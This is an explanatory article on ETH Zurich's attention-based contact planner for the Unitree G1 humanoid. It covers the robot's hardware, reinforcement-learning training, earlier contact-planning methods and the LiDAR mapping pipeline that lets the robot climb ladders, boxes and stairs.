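# ETH Zurich's attention-based contact planner (ACP) for humanoid robots

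## The robot, the paper and the terms needed to follow it

The attention-based contact planner (ACP) is a neural network that predicts where a humanoid robot should next touch the terrain, and with which parts of its body. It is part of a control system that researchers from ETH Zurich, Apple and NVIDIA presented in October 2026. The system runs on the G1, a small humanoid from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. The system lets the robot climb stairs, ladders and boxes, cross stepping stones, vault low walls and get up after falls, without a separate program for each skill.

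*Humanoid Mobility via Attention-based Contacts* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, its training and its tests. The work comes from ETH's Robotic Systems Lab. Three of the ten authors, Junzhe He, Kehan Wen and Chong Zhang, formulated the main ideas, trained the controllers and ran most of the experiments, while Vladlen Koltun and Marco Hutter secured the funding. The National University of Singapore is also listed as an affiliation because one of the lead authors has moved there from ETH.

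He and colleagues received funding from Apple, the robot maker Fourier Intelligence, an EU project, the Swiss research network NCCR Automation, three ETH programmes and Armasuisse W&T, the science and technology branch of Switzerland's defence procurement agency. Apple also had researchers on the work, though the paper carries the usual statement that its findings do not reflect Apple's views. The authors thank Unitree for help with the hardware but do not list it as a funder.

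The preprint's record gives 23 October 2026 as the submission date. A short Dutch news report, WATTBA's *Mensachtige robot van ETH Zürich klimt ladders en staat na een val* (2026), says the paper went online a day earlier and was under review by other scientists. WATTBA leads with a success rate of 92.5%, which is an average over eight simulated obstacle courses, not a result from the physical robot. A different project from the same weeks, Apple's HALO, has a similar success rate and also runs on the G1. HALO moves through unfamiliar rooms and handles objects there, and Yicai's *平均成功率91%！苹果研究团队披露机器人“大脑”进展* (2026) reports that it averaged 91% success over 360 real-world trials of single tasks.

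### The Unitree G1

Unitree lists the standing G1 as 1,320 mm tall (about the height of a nine-year-old child), 450 mm wide and 200 mm deep, with a weight of about 35 kg including the battery. Its thigh and calf together measure 0.6 m, a little more than the 0.5 m height of the standard vaulting wall in the ETH training set. Unitree's *G1 Brochure* (2025) gives a maximum joint torque of 120 newton-metres, enough to hold about 12 kg at the end of a one-metre lever, and a battery life of about two hours.

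The basic G1 has 23 motorised joints: six in each leg, five in each arm and one at the waist. Unitree also sells a research version, the G1 EDU, which has up to 43, with most of the extra joints in the hands and wrists. The ETH controller drives 23 joints, which suggests that they are the ones in the basic layout. If so, none is in a finger, and the controller cannot close a hand around a ladder rung.

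The robot carries a laser scanner (LiDAR) and a depth camera, which Kang Wei's user guide *G1* (2025) identifies as a Livox Mid-360 and an Intel RealSense D435i. The ETH system uses the LiDAR, located in the robot's head, to perceive the terrain. It sends out laser light and uses the reflections to measure the distance to each surface. The Mid-360 covers the full circle around the robot, but its measurements are sparse, so a narrow object such as a rung may return only a few of them.

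Mapping, the estimate of the robot's own position and the neural networks all run on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin NX, a compact computer for robots and other machines that have to process sensor data on the spot. The reseller Top3DShop's page *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot by Unitree Robotics* says this computer comes with the EDU version, so the ETH robot was probably an EDU. The robot doesn't need a cable to a larger computer or cameras in the room to track it, which matters for any use outside a laboratory.

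### How a controller of this kind learns

In robotics, a policy is a function that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. Here the policy is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the outputs are useful.

The policy's inputs include proprioception, the robot's sense of its own body. This consists of the position and speed of each joint, the trunk's rotation rate, the direction of gravity and the policy's own previous commands. Together these make 75 numbers per time step, and the networks receive the last five steps at once, covering a tenth of a second. None of these inputs comes from a touch sensor, which is a little surprising for a controller that plans by contacts. The policy has to infer whether a hand has met its rung from how the joints and trunk respond.

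Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error. The designers write a reward, a formula that scores every moment of the robot's behaviour. He and colleagues add points for, among other things, body parts close to their planned contact positions and progress toward the goal, and they subtract points for jerky commands, high torques and joints pressed against their limits. During training the policy varies its actions at random, and the algorithm makes actions that led to more reward more likely. Later rewards count for less than immediate ones, by a discount factor of 0.99 per step. At 50 steps a second, a reward about 1.4 seconds away has half the weight of an immediate one.

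The usual training algorithm for walking robots is proximal policy optimization (PPO), and the ETH group uses a customized version of it. One round runs as follows. Thousands of simulated robots act for 24 steps, about half a second. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward each situation should lead to. The difference between what followed an action and what the critic expected is the action's advantage, A: positive if things went better than expected, negative if they went worse. PPO then changes the policy so as to increase, averaged over all the recorded actions,

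min( r · A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) · A ),

where r is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and "clip" holds r between 0.8 and 1.2. Take an action with a positive advantage. Raising its probability improves the score until the probability is 20% higher than before, and beyond that point there is nothing further to gain in this round. The limit is there because the old policy produced the data, and such data are a poor guide to a policy that behaves very differently. After the update the robots act again with the new policy, and the critic drops out altogether once training ends.

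Training with PPO takes far more attempts than a physical robot could withstand. In the last stage of the ETH training, 8,400 simulated robots run in parallel, and together they gather a little over an hour of robot time in each round of PPO. The simulator, Isaac Lab, computes the physics of many robots at once on graphics processors.

A simulator never matches reality exactly, and a policy can come to depend on the simulator's errors. The standard remedy is domain randomization, which means varying the simulated physics so widely that the real robot should fall within the range. He and colleagues vary the friction coefficient between 0.3 and 1.2, change the torso's mass by between -2 and +4 kg, and delay signals by up to 20 milliseconds. They also add noise to the joint readings and terrain heights. A policy that copes with all of these variations has a fair chance of working on a real G1,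 though only hardware trials can confirm this.

Trial and error alone rarely finds good whole-body movements, such as climbing a ladder with the hands and feet in a suitable order. Many groups therefore supply reference motions, which are recorded or generated movements fitted to the robot's body that serve as examples. Usually, the policy receives a reward for keeping the robot's joints close to those of the example at each moment. The ETH system uses reference motions only during training.

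PPO, an RL algorithm, trains the network that moves the joints, while the contact planner learns by supervised learning. In supervised learning, each training example comes with a correct answer, and the algorithm reduces the gap between that answer and the network's output. The planner's correct answers are contacts that the simulated robot went on to make in successful attempts.

### Attention and joint control

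Attention lets a network draw on some of its inputs more than others. The network computes a query, which describes the information to look for at that moment, and a key, which describes each input. It compares the query with each key to get a score, and a fixed formula called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network then combines the inputs in these proportions. Because the scores depend on the query, the same inputs can receive different weights a moment later.

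ACP's inputs are points on the terrain, and each body part has its own query, so the weights show which points suit the left foot and which suit the right hand. In *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) from the same laboratory had already used attention to pick out the relevant parts of a terrain map for legged robots.

At the other end of the system, something has to turn the network's output into forces. The policy does not set motor torques directly. It gives each joint a target angle, and a simple proportional-derivative (PD) controller pulls the joint toward that angle:

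torque = stiffness × (target angle − measured angle) − damping × joint speed.

The first term works like a spring, and the second slows the movement so that the joint does not swing past its target. The joint does not have to reach the target. If the policy outputs an angle that would put the foot slightly below the surface of a step, the foot stops at the surface, and the remaining difference between the target and actual angles makes the joint press the foot against the step. A policy can learn to control force in this way even though it outputs only angles.

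### One control cycle

The laser scanner delivers about 20,000 points per scan, ten times a second. A program called DLIO combines them with motion measurements to estimate where the robot is, and corrects the distortion caused by the robot's movement during the scan. A mapping network and a fusion step add the new points, within 30 milliseconds, to a map of terrain heights with cells 3 cm wide. From this map the system takes a height scan, a coarser grid of terrain points around the robot with one height for each horizontal position.

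The two networks that decide on movement run faster, at 50 steps a second. At each step, ACP receives the height scan, the proprioception and a goal command from outside the system, which gives a horizontal direction and a relative heading. ACP then outputs a contact plan, which specifies whether each of nine body parts (feet, knees, hands, elbows and pelvis) should make a new contact within the next 1.5 seconds and, if so, where.

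The tracker, the second network, takes the contact plan, the proprioception, the goal command and a smaller height scan, and outputs 23 numbers. The system multiplies each number by 0.25 and adds it to the corresponding joint's default angle to get the target. The PD controllers then adjust the torques 200 times a second until the next targets arrive. Each laser scan is used for about five control steps, and each control step covers four torque adjustments. The planner looks 1.5 seconds ahead but makes a new plan 50 times a second, so a slip can change the plan almost at once.

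### What "single model" and "ACP" refer to

He and colleagues describe a single policy, and WATTBA describes one and the same learning system. Both descriptions are accurate in that the parameters stay the same whether the robot is on a staircase, on a ladder or flat on its back, and no switch selects a climbing mode or a get-up mode. The policy consists of two networks in series, ACP and the tracker. ACP has 786,993 parameters, and the tracker's layer sizes imply about 407,000 more. The total of about 1.2 million is far smaller than the billions in a language model, which is one reason everything fits on the robot's own computer. The mapping network is a third network, separate from the policy and trained on its own.

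In the paper, ACP means only the planner, the network that proposes contacts but does not move the robot. WATTBA uses the name for the whole approach, including joint control. The difference affects how to interpret the results, because a robot may miss a rung due to a bad plan, a tracker that failed to carry out a good one, or a map that had the rung in the wrong place. The whole controller, which includes mapping, ACP and the tracker, is better called the ETH system.

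## Why the system plans contacts rather than whole movements

A robot walking on flat ground alternates its feet, so it only has to decide where to put the next one. A humanoid that can also support itself on its hands, elbows, knees and pelvis has to decide which part should touch the terrain next, where and when. Each choice limits the later ones. For example, if a hand lands in the middle of a narrow ledge, there may be no room left for the knee.

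Nine body parts, each either touching or not, allow 511 combinations with at least one contact. If each part can also land on any of 100 spots, there are about 10¹⁸ possible arrangements. Most are physically impossible for the robot, but a controller still has to avoid them. Climbing onto a box also requires a series of arrangements, each leading to the next.

### Planning contacts by search

Escande, Kheddar and Miossec (2013), in *Planning contact points for humanoid robots*, split the problem into three interdependent choices: the order in which body parts make and break contact, the exact position of each contact, and the path of the body from one set of contacts to the next. Much of the difficulty arises because a planted foot should not slide, so the robot can only move it by putting its weight on something else and lifting it. Ordinary path planning looks for one continuous route past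 obstacles, which does not suit a problem where the robot must do this for every new foothold. The robot also has to touch some of the objects that it must not bump into.

The planner grows a tree of contact sets. It creates each candidate by adding one contact to the current set or removing one from it. For each candidate, an optimisation program searches for a whole-body posture that reaches the contacts, keeps the robot balanced, stays within the joint limits and avoids collisions. The planner discards candidates without such a posture and continues from the one that scores best on a measure of progress toward the goal.

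On HRP-2, a humanoid 1.54 m tall, this took 8.5 minutes for a ladder of about 2 m, 56 minutes for a crawl through a narrow tunnel, and about three hours to seat the robot at a table with a glass in its hand. For the tunnel and the table, the planner also needed a rough route consisting of four key postures. And the result was still only a series of contacts and postures, with the movement between them left to a separate program. Escande and colleagues used a single thread of a Pentium 4 processor, so a current computer would do better. To fit three hours into the 20 milliseconds of one ETH control step, however, would take a speed-up of about half a million. (The comparison is a little unfair, since ACP plans 1.5 seconds ahead and not the whole way to the chair.)

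In *An efficient acyclic contact planner for multiped robots* (2018), Tonneau, Del Prete and colleagues cut planning times to seconds in many cases. They illustrate the need for faster planning with the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US contest for disaster-response robots. Planning with several limbs was so slow there that teams had their robots climb stairs unsafely on two legs instead of using the handrails.

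Their shortcut is to plan a path for the trunk first and choose the contacts afterwards. Everywhere along the path, at least one surface must be within reach of the limbs, and a slightly enlarged model of the trunk must touch nothing. This test takes little computation because it ignores the exact positions of the arms and legs. A second program then follows the path and chooses the contacts limb by limb.

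For HRP-2, planning took an average of a quarter of a second for a staircase and 31 seconds for getting out of a car. The slowest car plan took almost five minutes. According to Tonneau and colleagues, earlier methods took 3.5 hours for a task about as hard as the car. The drawback is that a trunk path sometimes has no workable contacts. Planning succeeded every time on the stairs, but in only 77% of attempts with the car and 68% when the robot had to stand up with the help of a wall. Planning usually fails quickly enough to allow another try. More seriously, the method assumes a fully known environment and requires static balance in every planned posture, so it cannot plan a leap.

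Search methods have since become better at dynamic movements. In *Simultaneous Contact Sequence and Patch Planning for Dynamic Locomotion*, Dhédin, Zhao and Khadiv (2025) combine the kind of tree search used in game-playing programs with a physical model of the robot's whole body. For a simulated humanoid in front of a box 0.5 m high, the method found its first collision-free plan after 52 seconds. It went on to find 65 such plans, though some noticeably violated the physical constraints. Dhédin and colleagues consider the method too slow to change contacts while the robot moves, and suggest using it to produce training data for learned controllers.

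### Learning from rewards, examples and plans

Reinforcement learning does the heavy computation during training, so the finished network responds within milliseconds. Its weakness is exploration. For example, a robot that has to cross stepping stones gets no reward for crossing until its feet happen to land on the stones, and random variation in its actions rarely gets it that far.

Jenelten, He and colleagues (2023) show the effect in *DTC* with ANYmal, a four-legged robot. When an existing learned controller walked the robot across a gap of just 10 cm, it did not avoid the gap, and the hind legs got stuck. They also retrained another learned controller on the same terrains as their new method. This controller matched the new method on stairs and rough slopes but did clearly worse on stepping stones, beams and gaps.

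RL without examples has since become much better at placing feet, partly through the ETH laboratory's own attention-based map encoding. The objection from He and colleagues concerns the rest of the body. To get a robot onto a high box by rewards alone, a designer has to write a formula that indirectly leads it to place its hands, knees and feet in a useful order. A small change to the formula can produce a very different way of climbing, so the designer, too, has to go through a lot of trial and error.

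A recorded movement already contains a workable order. In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) trained simulated characters to learn skills by following examples, which is easier than searching for the skills from scratch. Later groups applied the idea to humanoid robots, using larger collections of human motion. The results look natural because the example specifies how the whole body should move, not just what it should achieve.

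Copying a recorded human movement causes problems when the terrain differs from the recording. If the person climbed a 50 cm box and the robot faces a 60 cm one, an exact copy puts the hands 10 cm too low. The controller can follow a reference motion well enough, but something has to produce a suitable one for each new place. According to He and colleagues, imitation therefore shifts the main problem from control to generating reference motions.

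A planner can generate movements for a robot to follow in real time. In Deep Tracking Control (DTC), an optimisation program plans footholds and a trunk movement for ANYmal, and a learned policy carries out the plan. Jenelten and colleagues trained the policy for two weeks on more than 4,000 simulated robots, using about 23 years of planned movement in total. The policy placed the feet within 2.3 cm of the planned spots on average. It crossed a small gap in ten out of ten attempts and a row of four gaps, each 0.6 m wide, in four out of four. It was also more robust than a conventional controller using the same planner. When ANYmal stepped into a gap that was missing from its map, it fell with the conventional controller but got out with the learned policy.

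This design already relies partly on planning contacts. The policy receives the horizontal position of each foothold, the joint angles at touchdown and the timing of the steps, but not the planned position of the trunk. Jenelten and colleagues could therefore replace the planner without retraining, which raised the height of box the robot could climb from about 0.40 to 0.48 m. The two planners produced different plans for the trunk but similar footholds.

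ANYmal, however, used only its feet, and always in the same trot with a stride of 0.93 seconds. The planner never had to choose which limb to move next, which is much of the difficulty on a humanoid. The robot also has to run an optimisation program continuously, and is limited by the program's simplifications. For example, the first planner considered the knees only roughly, which limited the height of the boxes.

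Several groups have since replaced the optimisation program with a network that generates the movement. The ETH laboratory did this in its earlier system, MGMT, which generates a full-body motion and then tracks it. According to He and colleagues, such networks produce expressive movements but have a problem where the robot has few places to support itself. A generated climb can look right overall while the hand misses the rung by a few centimetres.

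### What a contact fixes and what it leaves open

This history leads He and colleagues to ask how much of a reference motion a robot needs. Their answer is the contacts, meaning which part of the body touches the terrain, where, and when. For example, what matters at one point in a climb may be that a hand rests on top of a ledge. The elbow can be high or low, the trunk can lean left or right, and the legs can push off early or late. A planner that prescribes one whole movement rules out all the others that lead to the same contact, including the one that would suit a robot that has just slipped.

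Predicting contacts also requires far fewer values. Over 1.5 seconds at 50 steps a second, a full movement of the G1 consists of 23 joint angles at each of 75 steps, or 1,725 numbers, not counting the position of the trunk. A contact plan for the same period has nine yes-or-no values and at most 27 coordinates. Because the coordinates refer to places on the terrain, the planner can specify a position on the rung directly. In a full movement, the hand's position depends on the trunk and all the joints of the arm, so small errors in each can add up.

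He and colleagues support the idea with a study of human walking, *Gaze and the control of foot placement when walking in natural terrain* (2018) by Matthis, Yates and Hayhoe. The study recorded people's gaze and full-body movement as they walked outdoors over natural ground. The walkers adapted their gaze to the difficulty of the terrain but still looked about the same number of seconds ahead. This suggests that people use their eyes to prepare upcoming footholds rather than simply reacting to the ground beneath them.

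The walking study is good evidence for planning ahead, and ACP's fixed horizon of 1.5 seconds follows the same pattern. It is weaker evidence for the stronger claim that the rest of the movement can be left open. The participants walked, so the study doesn't cover the use of hands and knees, and a person who looks at the next foothold may well plan the movement of the trunk too.

Results from robots are more direct evidence for the claim, but they are mixed. Jenelten and colleagues found that their policy learned faster and stepped more accurately when it received the joint angles at touchdown along with the footholds. Learning how to bend a leg so that the foot reaches a given point was apparently hard. The ETH tracker doesn't receive these angles, yet in simulation, adding full reference movements to its input brought no consistent benefit.

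But the tracker learns coordination from recorded movements as well as contacts. On terrains with recorded movements, all three stages of training reward it for staying close to the recorded joint angles and trunk position. The planner sends the tracker contacts instead of a full movement, but the tracker learns how to move between those contacts largely from complete recordings. How much of a reference motion a robot needs therefore depends on whether it is still learning. He and colleagues say that the recordings guide the training, but their claim that the essential information lies "strictly" in the contacts is too strong for what the system does.

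### Contacts as commands for learned controllers

The idea of steering a learned controller by contacts is older than the ETH system, and one of its lead authors, Chong Zhang, had a part in it. In Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *WoCoCo*, the designers divide a task into stages, each with a list of contacts to make. A humanoid that has to jump across stones, for instance, goes through one stage per stone. Apart from a few general terms, the reward at each moment is

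correct − n · wrong + 2n² · F,

where "correct" and "wrong" are the numbers of limbs in right and wrong contact, n is the largest number of limbs that the task involves, and F is 1 if the robot fulfils the whole stage and 0 otherwise. For a jump with two feet, one foot in right and one in wrong contact gives 1 − 2 = −1, while two correct contacts with the required posture give 2 + 8 = 10. (The penalty does not apply in the first stage, where it would discourage the robot from trying anything.) A further reward grows with the number of completed stages. Without it, a robot that has reached a safe stone would have good reason to stay there.

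With this method, real humanoids jumped, carried a box, danced and climbed sideways along a mock cliff, all without reference motions. This only partly contradicts the view that rewards alone cannot produce whole-body skills, because people chose the contacts and wrote the sequence for every task in advance. Sensors or a human observer detected when the robot had completed a stage. Lack of space also limited the real jumps to one or two in a row with both feet.

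In *Learning to Act Through Contact*, Omar and Khadiv (2025) use one policy for each group of related tasks. For both the current contact and the next, the command gives each limb a location, a duration and a yes-or-no value for whether it should be in contact. One policy covers five gaits of a four-legged robot, another covers a humanoid's two-legged and four-legged gaits, and a third covers handling boxes with both hands. Here too, the researchers specified the contacts beforehand.

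To test whether contacts help a robot in new situations, Omar and Khadiv trained two policies for the four-legged robot to trot only forwards and backwards. One policy took contacts as its command and the other took a desired speed. When commanded to go sideways, the robot hesitated to move with the speed policy but walked sideways with the contact policy, which had never been rewarded for doing so. At higher speeds in the familiar directions, the speed policy worked slightly better. The sideways result fits the ETH argument well because a step to the side is just another foothold, so much of what the contact policy had learned about reaching footholds still applied.

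Two systems from 2026 add contacts to a description of the movement. *SceneBot* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses an ambiguity in reference motions. When both wrists move to the sides of a box, the joint angles can be nearly the same whether the robot is reaching for the box, touching it lightly or pressing hard enough to lift it. SceneBot's policy therefore receives a reference motion together with yes-or-no labels stating whether each foot, each wrist and the pelvis should touch the terrain or an object. For training, a program infers the labels from human recordings, mainly by finding body parts that are almost at rest, and builds matching steps and boxes around the movement. In use, a higher-level system or a person has to supply both the motion and the labels.

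Without the labels, the simulated robot's success at grasping objects fell to almost zero. On uneven terrain, a policy trained with labels still succeeded in 85% of tests after Chen and colleagues switched them off, compared with 100% when they were on. A policy trained without foot labels tended to misstep and fall. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from having the labels during training, which supports using contacts as guidance but makes them look less essential as commands.

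In *OmniContact* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the command combines the planned paths of a few key body parts with yes-or-no contact values for four limbs, up to 50 time steps ahead. A rule-based program generates this command. To carry a box, it follows a human-written template: approach, place the hands, lift, walk, release. It calculates the positions from the box's size and location, and a vision-language model can choose which box should go where. The system carried a box successfully in 98.7% of tests and completed a longer task of pushing and stacking boxes in 76.5%. The templates are easy to understand and quick to recalculate if the robot drops something. However, each skill needs its own template, which is manageable for boxes but much less so for rubble.

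All four controllers can carry out contacts that something else has chosen. Zhang and colleagues and Omar and Khadiv both mention that a contact planner could choose them, and the ETH system adds one. ACP gives a position for each contact and covers nine body parts, compared with OmniContact's four limbs. Nobody has to write a contact sequence in advance, but a person still sets the goal and, on complicated terrain, the intermediate goals.

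ACP is faster than the older search methods but lacks some of their safeguards. The planner of Escande and colleagues accepts a set of contacts only after it has found a balanced, collision-free posture. ACP makes no such check. Because it was trained on successful attempts, its plans are likely to work on similar terrain, but this is not guaranteed. ACP also cannot compare several long routes and discard those that reach a dead end after ten contacts. Constant replanning makes up for some of these limitations.

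### The backflip and the vertical jump

Very different movements can have the same contacts. In both a backflip and a vertical jump, the feet push off, the robot is briefly in the air, and the feet land near where they started. He and colleagues give this example and state that their system cannot handle such aerial movements.

Before take-off, a flip and a plain jump can give the tracker identical inputs: the same crouch, ground, goal and planned landing points. The tracker then has no basis for choosing between them. The trunk's rotation would distinguish them after take-off, but by then the choice has been made. Adding recordings of both movements to the training data would probably make things worse, because the rewards would train the same network to produce different movements from the same starting point.

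This is a minor loss for crossing terrain, since a robot that needs to get onto a box rarely has to use a particular movement, such as a somersault. It could matter in more ordinary tasks that depend on how the robot moves. A robot carrying a full cup up the stairs makes the same foot contacts as one carrying nothing, but it has to keep its trunk and arm much steadier. A contact plan also doesn't specify how hard a hand should press.

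For movements that share the same contacts, He et al. propose adding an input that describes the intended task, but they have not built it yet. A label such as "flip" or "jump" would be enough to separate the two movements and would add very little to the command. However, a person or another program would have to name the skill, which the system has not required so far. The paths of key body parts in OmniContact could probably tell a flip from a jump as well, but then a planner would again have to work out part of the movement for every new place.

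## From laser scans to a height map

ACP chooses contacts from points on a terrain map, so an error in the map carries over into the plan. In one hardware trial, a perception failure made the robot tip over.

### What the scanner covers

The Mid-360 scans a full circle horizontally. Its vertical range, according to its maker Livox, is from 7° below the scanner's own horizontal plane to 52° above. The scanner is mounted upside down in the G1's head, according to Unitree's developer page *Lidar service interface*, so on the robot it covers from about 7° above the horizontal to 52° below.

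A full-circle view is useful when the robot steps backwards. In *UniPoint*, a 2026 paper on a humanoid controller, a comparison system with a single forward-facing LiDAR could not cross complex terrain backwards because its scanner detected nothing behind the robot.

The vertical band leaves a blind area around the feet. If the scanner is 1.2 m above the floor, which is plausible for a robot 1.32 m tall, its steepest beams reach the floor 1.2 / tan 52° ≈ 0.94 m away. The planner's height scan extends only 0.8 m to the front and back and 0.5 m to each side, so when the robot stands upright on level ground, almost nothing in the height scan comes from the current laser scan. At a walking speed of 0.5 m/s, a patch of floor reaches the feet about two seconds after the scanner last measured it, and the system has to track how far the robot has moved in the meantime.

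### Tracking the robot's position with DLIO

DLIO, described in *Direct LiDAR-Inertial Odometry* (Chen, Nemiroff and Lopez, 2022), provides this information by combining laser scans with data from an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a sensor that measures acceleration and rotation rate.

DLIO first corrects the distortion within each scan. A robot that turns at one radian (57°) per second turns by almost 6° while a scan is in progress. A surface 2 m away then shifts by 20 cm between the first and last points, or about seven map cells. To undo this, DLIO adds up the IMU readings to get a rough path of the robot and calculates the position for each laser point between two readings as

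position(t) = p + v·t + ½·a·t² + ⅙·j·t³,

where p, v and a are the position, velocity and acceleration at the last reading, j is the rate at which the acceleration changes, and t is the time since that reading. A similar formula gives the rotation. The scanner's built-in IMU delivers 200 readings a second, so about 1,000 laser points arrive between two of them, and each gets its own correction.

Estimates based on IMU readings alone would soon drift, so DLIO compares the corrected scan with a map of earlier scans. It searches for the small shift and rotation that bring matching surfaces closest together, then uses the result to correct its estimates of position, velocity and the IMU's constant errors.

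On a recording with rotations of up to 3.5 radians per second, the typical position error was 20 cm without distortion correction, 8 cm with a correction based only on the nearest IMU reading, and 6 cm with the full method. Six centimetres is two map cells, but this error is for a 97 m route, and a foothold depends mostly on the drift over the last few seconds. To prepare the controller for such errors, He and colleagues shift the height scan by up to 5 cm horizontally and vertically during training and assume that the position estimate arrives 50 to 100 milliseconds late.

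By default, Chen and colleagues' DLIO deletes all points in a one-metre cube around the robot's centre, since they may belong to the robot itself. A humanoid on a ladder has several rungs inside that cube, so the ETH system probably needs a different filter for climbing.

Position estimates of this kind are more reliable than the speeds derived from them. Zhang, Klemm and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* that a drift of 1 cm within one control step of 20 milliseconds hardly affects a map but amounts to a speed error of 0.5 m/s. They therefore left the speed estimate out of the inputs to AME-2, their controller for a four-legged and a two-legged robot. The ETH policy for the G1 doesn't receive a speed estimate either.

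### Cleaning up a single scan

The G1's mapping pipeline is adapted from the one in AME-2, which uses depth cameras. It divides a 6 by 3 m area around the robot into about 20,000 cells, each 3 cm wide. A scan has about as many points, but they are unevenly spread and many land outside the area, so some cells receive several points and many receive none. If several points fall into one cell, the system keeps the highest, as AME-2 does, because the top surface usually matters most for locomotion. For example, it keeps a rung rather than the floor below it.

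Some of the measured points are wrong. A laser beam has width, so at the edge of a rung, part of the light hits the rung and the rest hits the floor behind it. The scanner may then report a distance between the two, which puts a point in mid-air.

AME-2 handles noise and gaps with a network that predicts a height and an uncertainty for every cell. A LiDAR leaves more gaps than a depth camera, and their pattern changes from scan to scan, so He and colleagues gave their network a simpler task. For each cell, it scores three options and picks the one with the highest score: keep the measured height, use the average of the neighbourhood, or leave the cell empty. Such a network cannot add a surface far from anything the scanner measured, whereas less constrained designs can. In one AME-2 test, a robot had to cross separate footholds and then climb a high platform. A network that produced the whole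 map from memory wrongly put solid ground under the robot's feet, and the robot missed its footing and did not recover.

The scores also provide the uncertainty. Converted to probabilities, they show how much weight the network gives each option. One natural way to express the uncertainty in metres is the standard deviation the height would have if the system picked an option at random with these probabilities. This formula is an illustration, since He and colleagues describe the idea without one. Say a cell has a measured height of 0.50 m and a neighbourhood average of 0.10 m. The uncertainty is 0.12 m if the probabilities are 90% and 10%, and 0.18 m if they are 70% and 30%. On a flat floor the two heights are nearly equal, so the uncertainty stays small even when the scores are close.

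### Combining scans and filling gaps

He and colleagues name the network as the main difference from AME-2, so the system presumably combines scans by AME-2's rule. The map stores a height and an uncertainty for each cell. When a new prediction arrives, it either replaces the stored height completely or changes nothing. The probability of replacement is

P = (1/s²new) / (1/s²new + 1/s²old),

where s is the uncertainty. Before applying this formula, the system raises s²new to at least half of s²old, so P never exceeds two thirds. It also ignores new predictions that are clearly less certain than the stored one, unless their uncertainty is below 0.2 m.

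The more common method averages old and new values and lowers the uncertainty with each update. Zhang and colleagues decided against it because a network may produce the same estimate for a hidden spot in scan after scan, and the map's uncertainty would keep falling without any new evidence.

AME-2 passes the uncertainties on to its controller, which did worse on unfamiliar terrain without them. The ETH system instead fills uncertain areas with the lowest height in the neighbourhood, then applies a median filter, which replaces each value with the median of those around it. He et al. justify this by noting that the scanner is in the robot's head, where fewer surfaces are hidden from it. Choosing the lowest height is cautious around gaps because an unknown spot next to a hole is treated as part of the hole. The median filter presumably applies only to the filled areas, since it would otherwise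 erase narrow rungs. A rung one cell wide takes up only three of the nine cells in a three-by-three block, so the filter would replace its height with that of the floor.

All this takes up to 30 milliseconds per scan on the onboard computer's processor, less than a third of the time between scans.

### Keeping the rungs in the map

Close to a ladder, some scans miss a rung and hit only the floor beneath it. Livox doesn't guarantee that the scanner detects thin objects less than a metre away. If the floor reading is as certain as the rung's stored height, each such scan has a 50% chance of replacing that height. After five such scans, or half a second, the rung would have a 1 in 32 chance of still being in the map.

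He and colleagues therefore added a rule for cells whose height uncertainty is below 0.15 m. The system discards any new point more than 0.15 m below the cell's estimated height, unless the scanner measured the point at an elevation angle above −40°. The elevation angle is the beam's angle from the horizontal and is negative when the beam points down.

For example, a scanner might be 1.2 m above the floor and a rung 0.5 m above it. When the scanner is 1 m from the rung horizontally, the beam to the floor directly below the rung has an angle of −arctan(1.2/1) ≈ −50°. The floor is 0.5 m lower than the rung and the angle is steeper than −40°, so the system discards the floor point and keeps the rung. From 2 m away, the angle to the same spot is −arctan(1.2/2) ≈ −31°. This is shallower than −40°, so the exception applies and the floor point may replace the rung. The result changes at a horizontal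 distance of 1.2 / tan 40° ≈ 1.43 m.

The exception probably exists so the system can correct the map. From farther away, a scan is more likely to hit the rung as well as the floor, and when it hits both, the system keeps the rung because it is the highest point in the cell. If repeated scans from there hit only the floor, the rung may have moved or never existed.

This correction is missing at close range. If someone stands next to the robot and then walks away, the new floor points are much lower and measured at a steep angle, so the map may keep the person as an obstacle until the robot measures the spot from farther away. The protected zone also grows as the robot climbs, extending to 2.6 m when the scanner is 2.2 m above the floor. He and colleagues designed the rule for ladders but report that the mapping still works on all the other terrains they tested.

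### Training the mapping network

The network learned entirely from synthetic data. For AME-2, Zhang and colleagues computed views of four kinds of virtual terrain: the controller's own training terrains, randomly stacked boxes, random bumpy surfaces and floating boxes. The robots could not cross many of these, but that does not matter for mapping. The variety reduced the average error score on unfamiliar terrain to 0.046, compared with 0.088 for a network trained only on the controller's terrains.

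He and colleagues used the same terrains and added overhanging bars and ladders leaning against boxes. They simulated noise in the position of each point and the mixed distances at edges. The model for the mixed distances comes from *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, by Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who built it for a different LiDAR. In their training simulation, 5% of the measurements at an edge disappear, and 20% move up to 70% of the way toward the surface behind. If a rung is 1.2 m from the scanner and the floor behind it is 1.8 m away, the false distance can be anything up to 1.62 m. He and colleagues adjusted the noise to the Mid-360. They compared each noisy grid with the true terrain to determine the right option for every cell, and the network learned to choose it.

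AME-2's controller also trained with the mapping pipeline running in the simulation, so it could adapt to the pipeline's particular mistakes. The ETH training instead imitates such mistakes with random noise and shifts. The simulated success rate of 92.5% doesn't test the mapping, because He and colleagues switched off sensor noise for that evaluation. The evidence for the mapping comes from the physical robot.

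### The coarser grids for the control networks

The two control networks receive heights sampled from the 3 cm map at points 10 cm apart. ACP gets a grid of 17 by 11 points, and the tracker gets 9 by 7, which covers 0.8 by 0.6 m. The fine map makes the height at each point accurate, but the networks get no heights between the points. When the robot faces a ladder squarely, a 4 cm wide rung can lie entirely between two rows and be missed. The grid moves with the robot, so it may pick up the rung at a later step.

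### What one height per position leaves out

People often call such a map 2.5-D because it stores only one height for each horizontal position. A table 0.75 m high looks the same in it as a solid block of that height. The robot could plan to climb onto the table but not to crawl under it, because the map doesn't show the space underneath.

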